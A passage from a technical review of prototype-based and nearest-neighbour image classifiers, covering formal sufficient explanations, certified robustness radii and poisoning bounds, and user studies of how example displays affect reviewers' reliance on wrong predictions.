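TesNet compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. One minus the cosine behaves somewhat like a distance but breaks the triangle inequality. For three directions in a plane at 0°, 45° and 90°, it is 0.29 for each 45° step, and the two steps add up to less than the value of 1 for going directly from 0° to 90°. The angles do obey the inequality. If a patch is 30° from a listed prototype, and that prototype is 50° from another, the patch is between 20° and 80° from the second one, so the cosine is between 0.17 and 0.94. The method assumes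 that the network scales every patch vector to length 1.

PIP-Net's prototype scores for a patch add up to 1, so a listed score of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for any other prototype at that patch. Its class weights are never negative and mostly 0, which allows another method. The program first lists every prototype with a weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. It then assumes that every unlisted prototype scores 1, and keeps adding to the list the prototype that most reduces the highest total among the other classes, until none of them can win.

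In the Gaussian version of ProtoPNet, each prototype has its own spread, and the network measures distance in units of that spread. The program converts these scaled distances to ordinary ones, applies the sphere method and converts back. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average score from its highest, so the program needs limits on both. If the highest is between 2 and 4 and the average is between 0.5 and 1, the difference is between 1 and 3.5.

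The table shows the average number of best matches the top-k method needed. Soria and colleagues could not train ProtoPool successfully on flowers or pets.

| Design | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | 16 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |

PIP-Net's lists for birds average 18 entries, which is close to what a person might read. The standard deviation is 38, so a few very long lists probably raise the average. The method based on PIP-Net's class weights shortened its lists to 103 entries for flowers and 30 for pets. Soria and colleagues conclude that networks with few, non-negative weights suit formal explanation best. They also state that PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on all three collections, although TesNet's average on pets was lower. A certifier who prefers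 PIP-Net for its short lists gives up some traceability, because its prototypes are not stored patches of training photographs.

*Beyond L2* prefers to measure an explanation's length as a share of the longest one possible. PIP-Net does very well by this measure on flowers, where the method based on scores adding up to 1 needed only 0.2% of the possible comparisons. But that is still 250 comparisons, and a reviewer's workload depends on how many she has to read.

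The geometric methods were often too slow. For ProtoPNet on birds, the sphere method averaged 41 minutes per decision, compared with one second for top-k. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, neither geometric method finished on birds within the time allowed. Soria and colleagues do not separate correct from wrong decisions in these results, so it is unclear whether length would work as a warning sign in the newer designs.

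The average for ProtoPNet on birds was 427 in the workshop paper, 239 in the main paper and 314 in the extension. Each paper used a different trained network. A published average could therefore be far off for another network of the same design, so a certifier needs the figure for the network she is reviewing.

### Where the guarantee begins

An abductive latent explanation guarantees the step from similarity scores to class, but it doesn't cover the encoder that produced the vectors behind those scores. The workshop paper explicitly assumes that the encoder represents the image properly. If a photograph of a car had a headlight that scored 8 against the royal's beak, a score of 3 against the emperor's neck patch and no other score above 3, it would satisfy the explanation for photograph 1, and the network would be guaranteed to classify it as a royal penguin. A reviewer also can't tell by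 looking whether a second photograph satisfies the explanation, because only the encoder can supply its scores. If noise or compression changes the scores, the explanation no longer applies, and guarantees about changes to the image itself require a different kind of proof.

Wrong decisions have sufficient explanations too. A list of every score always determines the predicted class, whatever the photograph shows, and for some wrong decisions far fewer scores are enough. If the penguin in photograph 1 were really an emperor, the two-entry list would still guarantee the answer "royal penguin".

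The guarantee also depends on accurate arithmetic. Soria and colleagues found that existing software libraries make significant errors when computing distances, so the researchers sometimes widened their limits to compensate. This protects the guarantee but can make the explanation longer. An assessor should check that the developer has also allowed for these errors.

The length of the explanations remains the main obstacle for human readers. Soria and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that it would be dishonest to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable, though they still put sufficiency before brevity. Deleting or merging prototypes after training would shorten the explanations, but it can reduce accuracy, as the attempt to remove background prototypes from ProtoPNet did.

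An operator could keep the display of ten matches and have the program report whether they pass the check. The reviewer would then know when other matches might have changed the answer, but she would be trusting the program's proof rather than following it herself. The published averages do not give the share of test decisions in which the ten displayed matches pass, but a certifier could ask for it, with separate figures for correct and wrong decisions.

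## What can be proved about a distance-based decision?

A robustness certificate, unlike a sufficient explanation, covers changes to the input itself. The proof takes a few lines for a classifier that compares inputs directly with stored examples.

### The hypothesis margin

In the loan example, the query at (1, 2) is √5 = 2.236 from Case A ("grant") and 2 from Case B ("refuse"), without squaring. Suppose the applicant's figures change and her point moves a distance r. By the triangle inequality, her distance to any fixed point changes by at most r. At worst, B becomes r farther away and A becomes r nearer, so the classifier still refuses her as long as

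2 + r < 2.236 − r

which means that r must be below (2.236 − 2)/2 = 0.118. This is the hypothesis margin. The same argument works with thousands of cases. If the nearest case is at distance d₁ and the nearest case with another label is at d₂, no case with another label can come closer than d₂ − r, and the decision holds while r is below (d₂ − d₁)/2. Squared distances do not obey the triangle inequality, so the distances have to be unsquared.

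In the lender's units, 0.118 is £1,180 of debt, so the decision would have been the same if the lender had misrecorded the applicant's debt by less than that. Koby Crammer and colleagues, who introduced the margin in 2002, defined it by moving the stored points instead of the input, which gives the same number. The debts in A's and B's files could therefore both be wrong by up to £1,180 without changing this decision, which is useful to an auditor who doubts the files.

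A move smaller than the margin cannot change the label, but it can change which case is displayed. If another refused applicant were at a distance of 2.05 from the query, a move of little more than 0.025 could make that applicant the nearest case instead of B. An operator who also wants the displayed case to stay the same should set the margin to half the gap between the two nearest cases, whatever their labels.

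### The exact distance to the boundary

The hypothesis margin allows for a move directly away from B and directly towards A at the same time. This is possible only if the query lies on the line between them. For Euclidean distances, Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use the fact that the points equally far from two prototypes form a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more features. The distance from the query to that boundary is

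(d₂² − d₁²) / (2D)

where D is the distance between the two prototypes. For the loan query, this is (5 − 4)/(2√13) = 0.139.

The formula equals the hypothesis margin multiplied by (d₁ + d₂)/D. This factor is 1.17 here and is never less than 1. It can be much larger when the input is far from both prototypes and the prototypes are close together.

The certified radius also depends on how one measures a change. It is 0.139 for Euclidean length (the L2 norm). If the limit applies to each feature separately (the L∞ norm), the radius is only 0.1, because both features can change by the full amount. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the radius is 0.167.

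Some changes to an input are impossible. The nearest point on the boundary represents an applicant with 0.885 missed payments, but missed payments are whole numbers. If they stay at one, the debt has to fall by £2,500, a distance of 0.25, before the decision changes. Voráček and Hein use the same idea for images. They exclude points where a pixel would be darker than black or brighter than white, and can often certify a larger radius as a result.

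When each class has several prototypes, a rival prototype must come closer to the input than every prototype of the winning class to change the decision. Finding the exact radius means solving a small optimisation problem for each rival that might be the first to do this. Comparing the rivals with only the nearest winning prototype is quicker and still gives a safe lower bound. The exact calculation is practical for Euclidean classifiers, but Voráček and Hein show that it is NP-hard for classifiers that use the L∞ distance, so no known method is fast in general.

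### Certified results on images

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves that the hypothesis margin is a valid certificate for any seminorm. A seminorm measures length but may ignore some changes, for example when a learned matrix gives a feature no weight. The certificate needs only one extra arithmetic operation after the prediction.

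They compared prototype classifiers with neural networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers the stated radius. For digits, the Euclidean radius was 1.58, enough to turn two black pixels white or to change all 784 pixels by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. For photographs, it was 0.14. The table shows their error rates as accuracies.

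| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: certified | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: certified | Runs of the model per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning vector quantization | 95.8 | 34.4 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 1 |
| The same with prototypes that vary along learned directions | 97.1 | 44.7 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 1 |
| Neural network with a deterministic proof | 88.1 | 44.5 | 61.2 | 52.0 | At least 749 (digits) or 3,073 (photographs) |
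| Neural network certified by random sampling | 98.9 | 69.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 100 |

The sampling method classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the votes to estimate a safe radius, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. It had the highest accuracy and certified accuracy on both collections, but the prototype classifiers were faster. Learning vector quantization certified the whole test set in the 15 seconds that another sampling method took to certify one photograph.

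An operator can compute the margin for every decision in service and reject inputs whose margin is below a limit. This catches every alteration that is smaller than the limit and changes an input's label, because the altered input must then be within the limit of the original, which has a different label. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel on digits, the rule also rejects about 20% of ordinary digits.

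Two years later, Voráček and Hein calculated exact radii for the digit classifier in the first row. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58 rose from 34.4% to 67.1%, although the classifier had not changed. For their own digit classifier, the average radius was 0.39 using the hypothesis margin and 1.99 using the exact calculation. A certifier who sees a low certified accuracy should therefore ask which bound the developer used.

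They also trained prototypes to maximise the tighter bound. The resulting classifier was 97.3% accurate, and its certified accuracy, the share of decisions that were both correct and certified, was 73.0% at 1.58. The best deterministic method for neural networks in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 62.8%. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stored every training digit was 96.9% accurate, but its certified accuracy was only 47.3%. A certifier who prefers real cases to learned prototypes, because she can check their records, may have to accept weaker guarantees.

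### Neighbours that vote

With k = 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier is a prototype classifier that stores every case, so the same proofs apply. For larger k, the margin depends on different cases. With two labels and k = 3, the winning label is the one whose second-nearest case is closer to the input. If the two nearest refused applicants are at distances 2.0 and 2.4 and the two nearest successful ones are at 2.2 and 3.0, the classifier refuses, and the margin is half the gap between 2.4 and 3.0, or 0.3.

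*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) describes itself as the first work to verify nearest-neighbour models. Verification methods for neural networks did not apply because a nearest-neighbour classifier's output jumps from one label to another instead of changing gradually. Earlier researchers had attacked such classifiers, but an attack shows only that a change of a certain size can alter the label, not that every smaller change is harmless. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) derives a lower bound on the size of change needed to alter the label for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers whose distance is defined by a learned matrix.

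Voting also makes it possible to guarantee that a decision withstands a limited number of errors in the training data. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can change, add or remove training examples. Each altered example can at worst replace one vote for the winner with one for the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The decision therefore holds if the number of altered examples is less than half the lead.

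With five neighbours voting 4 to 1, the lead is 3 and the decision stays the same if any one case is altered. With 101 neighbours voting 70 to 31, it stays the same if any 19 are altered. With k = 1 there is no guarantee, because the lead is 1 and a single bad record can decide the outcome. These limits also apply to honest mistakes, such as the clerk's wrong label on Case B.

This protection conflicts with readability, because Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 in their main experiments, which is more cases than any reviewer could read. They also tested a version in which every case within a fixed radius of the input votes. With 1,000 altered training digits, its certified accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than that of two other methods. Those methods train many classifiers on parts of the data and let them vote, so one altered example can corrupt several classifiers, whereas it can corrupt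 only one neighbour's vote in the fixed-radius version.

Part of the advantage came from considering several decisions together. An attacker with three altered examples may be able to reverse either of two decisions but not both, and proving each decision separately would count both as lost. The fixed-radius version allows proving them together, which raised its certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 altered digits.

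The proof requires the distance to stay fixed, so it fails if the lender rescales features by the range of the stored cases. A learned encoder raises a similar problem, because an attacker may also have tampered with its training data. Jia and colleagues therefore used hand-designed image features in most experiments. With a pre-trained encoder on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy with 500 altered examples improved by 43.0%, but they had to assume nobody had poisoned the encoder.

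### Classifiers that add up evidence

The robust prototype network that Saralajew and colleagues published in 2024 adds up similarity scores. Each score can take the form e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance from the input to a prototype and σ controls how quickly the score falls as d grows. If the input moves by r, each distance changes by at most r, so each score rises or falls by at most a factor of e^(r/σ).

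In the simplest version, every prototype has the same σ and only the presence of a part counts as evidence. The winning class's total p₁ then shrinks at most by that factor, while the runner-up's total p₂ grows at most by the same factor. The decision holds while r is below

(σ/2) ln(p₁/p₂)

If σ is 1 and the totals are 0.6 and 0.3, the certified radius is 0.35. If A and B are the only prototypes and each has a weight of 1, the formula again gives the hypothesis margin, 0.118. When the absence of a part also counts as evidence, the same reasoning leads to a quadratic equation.

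These bounds can be very loose, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a classifier is fragile. On MNIST, with a Euclidean radius of 1, Saralajew and colleagues certified 15.2% of digits for a version trained for robustness. The simpler learning vector quantization reached 32.3%, although it was less accurate overall and did slightly worse under attack. They attribute the lower figure to repeated use of the triangle inequality, with the worst case assumed at every step. The version whose prototypes vary along learned directions had a certified accuracy of 0.0% but classified 84.5% of digits correctly under a strong suite of attacks.

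When the network has an encoder, the proof covers only changes to the embedding.

### Why an encoder voids the certificate

An operator of a deep prototype network can still compute the hypothesis margin from the distances between embeddings. But this margin limits how far the embedding can move without changing the decision, not how much the input can change, for example when someone compresses a scan or adds noise to it.

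A large margin in the encoded space does not guarantee that a small change to the input will leave the decision unchanged. Suppose an encoder turns every debt below £20,000 into 0 and every other debt into 100, and the classifier has a "grant" prototype at 0 and a "refuse" prototype at 100. Every applicant then coincides with a prototype and has a margin of 50, the largest possible. Yet an applicant who owes £19,999 gets the loan and one who owes £20,000 does not. Real encoders are usually continuous, but they can be almost as steep in places.

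The repair is to limit how much the encoder stretches distances. Suppose that, for every input y near x, the distance between the embeddings φ(x) and φ(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. Such an encoder is locally L-Lipschitz around x. Suppose also that the classifier gives the same label to every embedding within ε of φ(x). If y is within ε/L of x, then

distance from φ(x) to φ(y) ≤ L × distance from x to y ≤ L × ε/L = ε

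so y gets the same label as x. The whole network is therefore robust within a radius of ε/L at the input, provided that the limit on stretching holds throughout that radius. For example, an encoder that leaves missed payments alone and multiplies debt by 10 has L = 10. A margin of 0.5 between embeddings then guarantees a radius of 0.05 at the input.

A small L does not by itself make a network more robust. Halving every number in the embedding halves L, but it also halves the distances between embeddings and therefore the margin, so the radius ε/L stays the same. An encoder that maps every input to the same point has L = 0 but cannot distinguish one input from another.

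### Training the encoder to stretch less

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove this composition theorem and test a way to keep L small that takes little computation. They add random noise to each training image to make a neighbour, then penalise the encoder if the two embeddings are more than L times as far apart as the two images. They set L to 0.032. They train the encoder with an ordinary output layer, freeze it, and compare three classifiers that use its embeddings: that output layer, a support vector machine, and learning vector quantization with one prototype per class. Each prototype starts as a training image, and training then adjusts its pixels, so a reader can still view it as an image.

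They tested the classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. One test used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error. When the attack could change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.20, a fifth of the range from black to white, the prototype classifier with the new encoder labelled 52.9% of digits correctly. The accuracy of every classifier with an ordinary encoder fell to nearly zero.

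The table shows results for the prototype classifier. The required change is the average Euclidean size of the smallest change that another attack could use to alter the label. The last two rows are for the new encoder on the noisy training pairs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary encoder | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy, new encoder | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
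| Required change, ordinary encoder | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Required change, new encoder | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Pairs stretched by more than 0.032 | 25% | 95% | 55% |
| Average stretch | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.041 |

The benefit is clear on digits. On CIFAR-10, the required change did not increase, and on Imagenette the increase was within the variation between training runs. Under projected gradient descent, the new encoder helped the prototype classifier on CIFAR-10, but on Imagenette the support vector machine was generally stronger. Khan and colleagues expected the two classifiers to perform alike, because both leave a wide margin between classes, and they cannot yet explain the difference.

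They describe the robustness as empirical rather than certified, because they enforce the limit L only by sampling. The theorem requires every input near x to satisfy this limit, but even on digits, a quarter of the sampled pairs broke it. The average stretch cannot replace L, because an attacker can look for the direction with the largest stretch. Making the penalty ten times as strong reduced the violations on Imagenette to 13%, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 30.7%.

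Without a proof, the result depends on the strength of the attacks. Khan and colleagues used three attacks, each with a single random start. They cite a study in which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein retested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. They also report that in their own early experiments, they mistakenly made the attack work against the stretching penalty as well as the classifier, so the model appeared much more robust than it was.

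A valid certificate requires an upper bound on L. Multiplying the largest possible stretch of each layer gives one, but it can be loose. For example, three layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give a bound of 8, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by nearly that much. The certified radius may then be far too small to be useful. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for a two-layer network.

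### Stable mistakes and unsuitable distances

The refusal caused by the clerk's wrong label on Case B also has a valid certificate, with a margin of 0.118. Published figures for certified accuracy exclude wrong decisions, which researchers can identify because they know the true labels. An operator using the program does not know them, and the program reports a positive margin whether a decision is right or wrong.

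Strange inputs can have larger margins than ordinary ones. The mistyped application with 100 missed payments and £2 million of debt is 223.6 from A and 220.5 from B. Its margin is 1.56, about 13 times that of the original query, and its exact distance to the boundary is 192. An operator who treats a large margin as a sign of reliability would trust the mistyped application more than the original. The limit on distance to the nearest case is needed here too.

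The certificate may also use a distance that poorly reflects the changes that occur in use. Suppose that moving a digit one pixel sideways turns 12 black pixels white and 12 white pixels black. That change has a Euclidean size of √24 ≈ 4.9, about three times the radius of 1.58 in the published comparisons, although a person would hardly notice it. With a learned matrix distance, the certificate allows much larger changes to features with little weight than to features with a lot of weight. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann warn that such a classifier may appear fragile in tests that use an ordinary norm.

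Voráček and Hein tried LPIPS, a distance designed to match human perception, which compares the embeddings of two images in a fixed neural network. With it, their CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. A conventional network trained to resist changes measured by LPIPS had an accuracy of 71.6%, which fell to 9.8% under attack at the same radius. But when an attacker could change each pixel by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, their classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. The certificates remained valid because those small pixel changes moved the embeddings beyond the certified radius.

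A certifier can check whether a certified radius is relevant by measuring the changes that occur in practice. For medical scans, she could compress a sample of images as the hospital does, or take two scans of the same patient, and compute the distance between the two images in each pair using the certificate's norm. If most of those distances exceed the certified radius, the certificate doesn't cover most of these changes, and she needs to test the classifier directly on those scans.

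## Do reviewers decide better when they are shown examples?

A robustness certificate can cover a wrong decision as well as a right one, so someone still has to catch the mistakes. A radiologist who sees similar past scans beside a proposed diagnosis could catch them only if the scans help her tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. A good display would lead her to accept right diagnoses more often and reject wrong ones more often, but her average accuracy would not show whether both had happened.

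Suppose a classifier labels 100 scans "tumour" or "no tumour" and gets 80 right. The table gives invented results for a radiologist who reviews its labels with and without seeing similar scans.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Right decisions in total (of 100) | 74 | 82 |

With examples, she makes eight more right decisions but accepts 12 of the 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 6. Researchers call accepting a system's wrong output over-reliance. Her total of 82 is also hardly better than the 80 she would get by accepting every diagnosis.

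The comparison would reverse if the classifier were worse. If 50 outputs were right and 50 wrong, and she accepted and rejected each kind at the same rates as before, her accuracy would fall from about 73% to 66%. A certifier who reads a published accuracy figure therefore needs to know how many wrong outputs the researchers included and how participants did on those alone.

### Can people read part-prototype explanations?

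Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) describe the experiments in *HIVE* as the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 50 paid crowdworkers for each study. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, a prediction and its explanation, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers left out species names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge of birds. For comparison, other groups saw heatmaps, which colour the regions of the photograph that influenced the prediction.

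| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Heatmap (BagNet) | 75.6% | 57.6% |

ProtoPNet had the widest gap between the two columns, but it was only about 20 points. If a network were right 80% of the time and a reviewer behaved like these participants, about 15% of the predictions she accepted would be wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions. She would also reject more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

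In a second task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. For both prototype networks, this task used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it did not test whether people notice errors.

Every group saw explanations, because participants would have learned nothing from a bare prediction with no species name. The study therefore can't show whether prototypes made people more or less likely to believe a wrong prediction. It does show that participants judged similarity differently from how the networks scored it. The correlation between participants' similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06, which is close to no relationship.

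Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds. For a high-risk use such as autonomous driving, where over-reliance would do more harm, they wanted 10.9 points.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between three automatic scores of heatmap quality and what participants did. They report that this agrees with an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people judged whether a model's predictions were correct. Although these results concern heatmaps, they are a reason not to replace user tests of prototypes with automatic scores.

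Davoodi and colleagues later criticised HIVE for asking for fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and for hiding the similarity scores. They also objected that it marked regions with rectangles, which can cover more than the network responded to. In their own experiments, crowdworkers answered simpler questions about six part-prototype designs trained on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals. The table gives the results for four of the designs.

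| Design | Prototypes that people found acceptable | Matches that people found similar | Network's answers that people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People often recognised what a prototype showed but did not see the same thing in the matching region of the new image. They judged fewer than half of the matches similar even for TesNet, the best design.

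The results in the last column are much better, but the task was easier. Participants saw the ten best matches, each with a class number and a confidence figure, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They could do this by tallying the numbers without looking at the pictures, although the tally is much harder with ProtoPool's shared prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten best prototypes alone gave the same answer as the whole network, which was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions. Reviewers also have a different task, because they normally see the network's answer and have to work out whether it is right.

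In their 2026 paper on ProtoSSL, Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students to judge prototypes for 20 heart traces covering four diagnoses. The students did not know which of two networks had produced each prototype. They rated 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4% for a network that had learned its prototypes from labelled traces. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing, against 67.9% of the other network's. The reported p-value for both differences is 0.0156, the smallest the test can give with seven people, so all seven students must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions.

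However, the network the students liked less was more accurate on the full dataset. It scored 0.900 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, while ProtoSSL scored 0.881. Both networks had diagnosed all 20 cases correctly. The students might have found the matches just as convincing if the diagnoses had been wrong, in which case a convincing match would have done harm.

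### Similar examples beside a prediction

Other researchers have tested displays that show similar training examples alongside a separate model's prediction. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 students, crowdworkers and other volunteers to identify birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each candidate species. Participants answered first, then saw the model's suggestion and could change their answer. The model's suggestion was correct for 7 of the 12 photographs.

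One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw which pixels had influenced it, a third saw the two most similar training photographs, and a fourth saw those photographs with the influential pixels marked.

| What accompanied the suggestion | Gain in accuracy | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers kept after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 points | 41.1% | 88.8% |
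| Influential pixels | 4.1 points | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 7.3 points | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar photographs with pixels marked | 5.5 points | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Participants' accuracy rose by almost exactly the same amount with similar photographs as with no explanation. But those who saw the photographs seemed readier to follow the model both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The photographs would therefore appear to make no difference if only the gain in accuracy were measured.

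The fall from 88.8% to 79.3% in that group alone could be due to chance. When Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw photographs, the difference from the group without explanations was statistically significant, and likely between 1 and 25 points. The harm is therefore reasonably well supported, but its size is very uncertain.

In a second part of the experiment, participants had to guess the model's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both photographs showed the suggested species, participants who saw the photographs guessed it 33.6 points more often than those who saw only the influential pixels. Recognizing the model's suggestion did not help them reject it.

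*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study, had a more favourable result. Its team is not the one that developed ProtoPNet. The study had 26 participants, most with machine learning experience. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies.

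Each participant first decided 16 items alone, then went through them again with a model's prediction, thinking aloud. For half of the items, the screen showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it showed the two nearest training cases, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it. The researchers deliberately included many errors, so the model was right about only 62.5% of the items.

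When participants saw the nearest cases, their average accuracy rose from about 60% to 71% on both tasks, higher than either they or the model achieved alone. The table adds up the published counts for the two tasks to show where the improvement came from. Each cell gives the number of correct decisions without the model, then with it.

| Explanation | When the model was right (130 decisions) | When the model was wrong (78 decisions) |
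|---|---|---|
| Two nearest cases | 88 → 114 | 38 → 34 |
| Feature contributions | 95 → 114 | 31 → 16 |

Showing nearest cases harmed participants' decisions much less than showing feature contributions did, but it met only half of the standard set out above. Participants made good use of correct outputs but handled wrong ones no better than they had on their own. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the explanation rather than the prediction.

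The most useful finding is that when the model was wrong about an item, participants did much better if it had also mislabelled both of the item's nearest neighbours. They gave the right answer in 20 of 23 such decisions, but in only 14 of 55 when the model was right about at least one neighbour. Two mislabelled neighbours were a warning sign with no false alarms, because the model never mislabelled both neighbours of an item it got right. But this sign appeared for fewer than a third of the wrong outputs, and the numbers are small and come from people who each made several decisions.

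### Why the results differ

The two studies gave participants different information. Casolin and colleagues showed similar photographs without their labels or the model's predictions for them, because they wanted the photographs to carry the same information as the marked pixels. For nearly all the birds, both photographs showed the species the model had suggested, so they could only support that suggestion. In the smaller study, participants could see from the labels that the model had made mistakes on similar examples.

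Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature contributions did. Wang and Yin had shown only examples that their model classified correctly, so the display gave no sign that the model might be wrong.

The results are also more similar than they look. Participants in the smaller study gave 38 right answers on their own where the model was wrong. After seeing the nearest cases, they kept 24 of these (63%), a smaller share than the 79.3% in the bird study. They made up for most of the 14 they lost by correcting 10 of the 40 answers that both they and the model had got wrong. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the bird participants could see their first answer while they reconsidered it and the others answered afresh, often without recognising the item. Still,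 labelled examples evidently did not stop wrong predictions from leading people to abandon right answers.

The type of data probably matters too. A photograph of a lookalike species is persuasive at a glance, whereas a biography takes longer to compare, and readers can learn from it what to look for. For example, one participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography and the two nearest to it, both of professors, all mentioned sophisticated art venues.

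Expertise may not protect people from being misled by examples. Participants in the smaller study did discount the model when they had strong opinions of their own. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew something about drivers' pay. In the bird study, however, the groups differed only among the more skilled participants. Casolin and colleagues also cite work by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more susceptible than others to good examples that supported wrong advice. Experts may see real resemblances that a novice would miss, and take them as confirmation.

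People who know little about the task can't judge whether two cases are alike in the respects that matter, so to spot errors they rely on visible signs that the model is unreliable. The five weakest participants in the smaller study improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when shown the nearest cases, but five people are too few to establish much.

Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Du and colleagues, which found no significant difference between examples and feature contributions in how often people in a clinical setting accepted a recommendation. None of the percentages in this section come from professionals reviewing wrong outputs in their own field. A hospital relying on its radiologists to catch errors should therefore test the display on them, using cases that include a known number of wrong diagnoses.

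### Showing the opposing case

The nearest case with a different label is the obvious evidence to show a reviewer who might accept a wrong prediction. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested how people respond to it. Their 89 participants, nearly all with a background in science or engineering, each saw 12 predictions of whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. About half of the predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which. Each prediction came with the nearest case, either alone or with one of three additions: a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison in sentences, or the nearest case on the other side of the limit.

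Adding the opposing case made the explanation less convincing to participants and reduced their trust in the system's future decisions, each by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how informative the explanation was were also lower when the researchers controlled for wrong predictions and for how similar the nearest case was.

Gates and colleagues had expected the opposing case to help, and they treat the lower ratings as a drawback. For a reviewer, lower ratings may be an advantage. A system that is wrong half the time deserves little trust, yet none of the four displays received a negative average rating. Lower ratings would be useful if they fell mainly on the wrong predictions, but the study did not establish this, and it asked participants for ratings instead of decisions.

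A little evidence suggests that opposing cases sometimes help. Gates and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Doyle and colleagues added an opposing case to recommendations in several domains, including whether to admit children with a lung infection to hospital. Participants found the opposing case useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong, but it had little effect overall.

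The 20 right decisions out of 23 described above give stronger support for showing the model's record on nearby cases. Many of the classifiers in earlier sections would not display such a warning unless a developer added it. With k = 1, the nearest case always has the label that the classifier returns, and a ProtoPNet display for the predicted species contains only prototypes of that species, so neither shows any examples that disagree with the prediction.

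An operator of a nearest-neighbour classifier can add the record fairly easily. The program removes a stored case, classifies it using the remaining ones, and notes whether the answer matches the label. The screen can then show, for example, that the classifier misclassifies two of the three displayed cases. For a neural network, the operator should use labelled examples that were not used in training, because the network may have fitted its training examples so closely that it makes no mistakes on them, and the warning would then never appear.

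### Showing distances

A reviewer who sees three similar cases may give them equal weight even if one is far closer than the others. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a display meant to prevent this. When a bank's model flags a transaction, the analyst sees past transactions as points on a chart. The distance between two points shows roughly how different the transactions are, and the colour of each past transaction's point shows whether it was really fraudulent.

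The developers tested the idea with a simulated analyst. In one version, the analyst ignores distance and estimates the chance of fraud as the share of displayed cases that were fraudulent. In the other, the analyst weights each case by one divided by its distance, as in the weighted vote described earlier.

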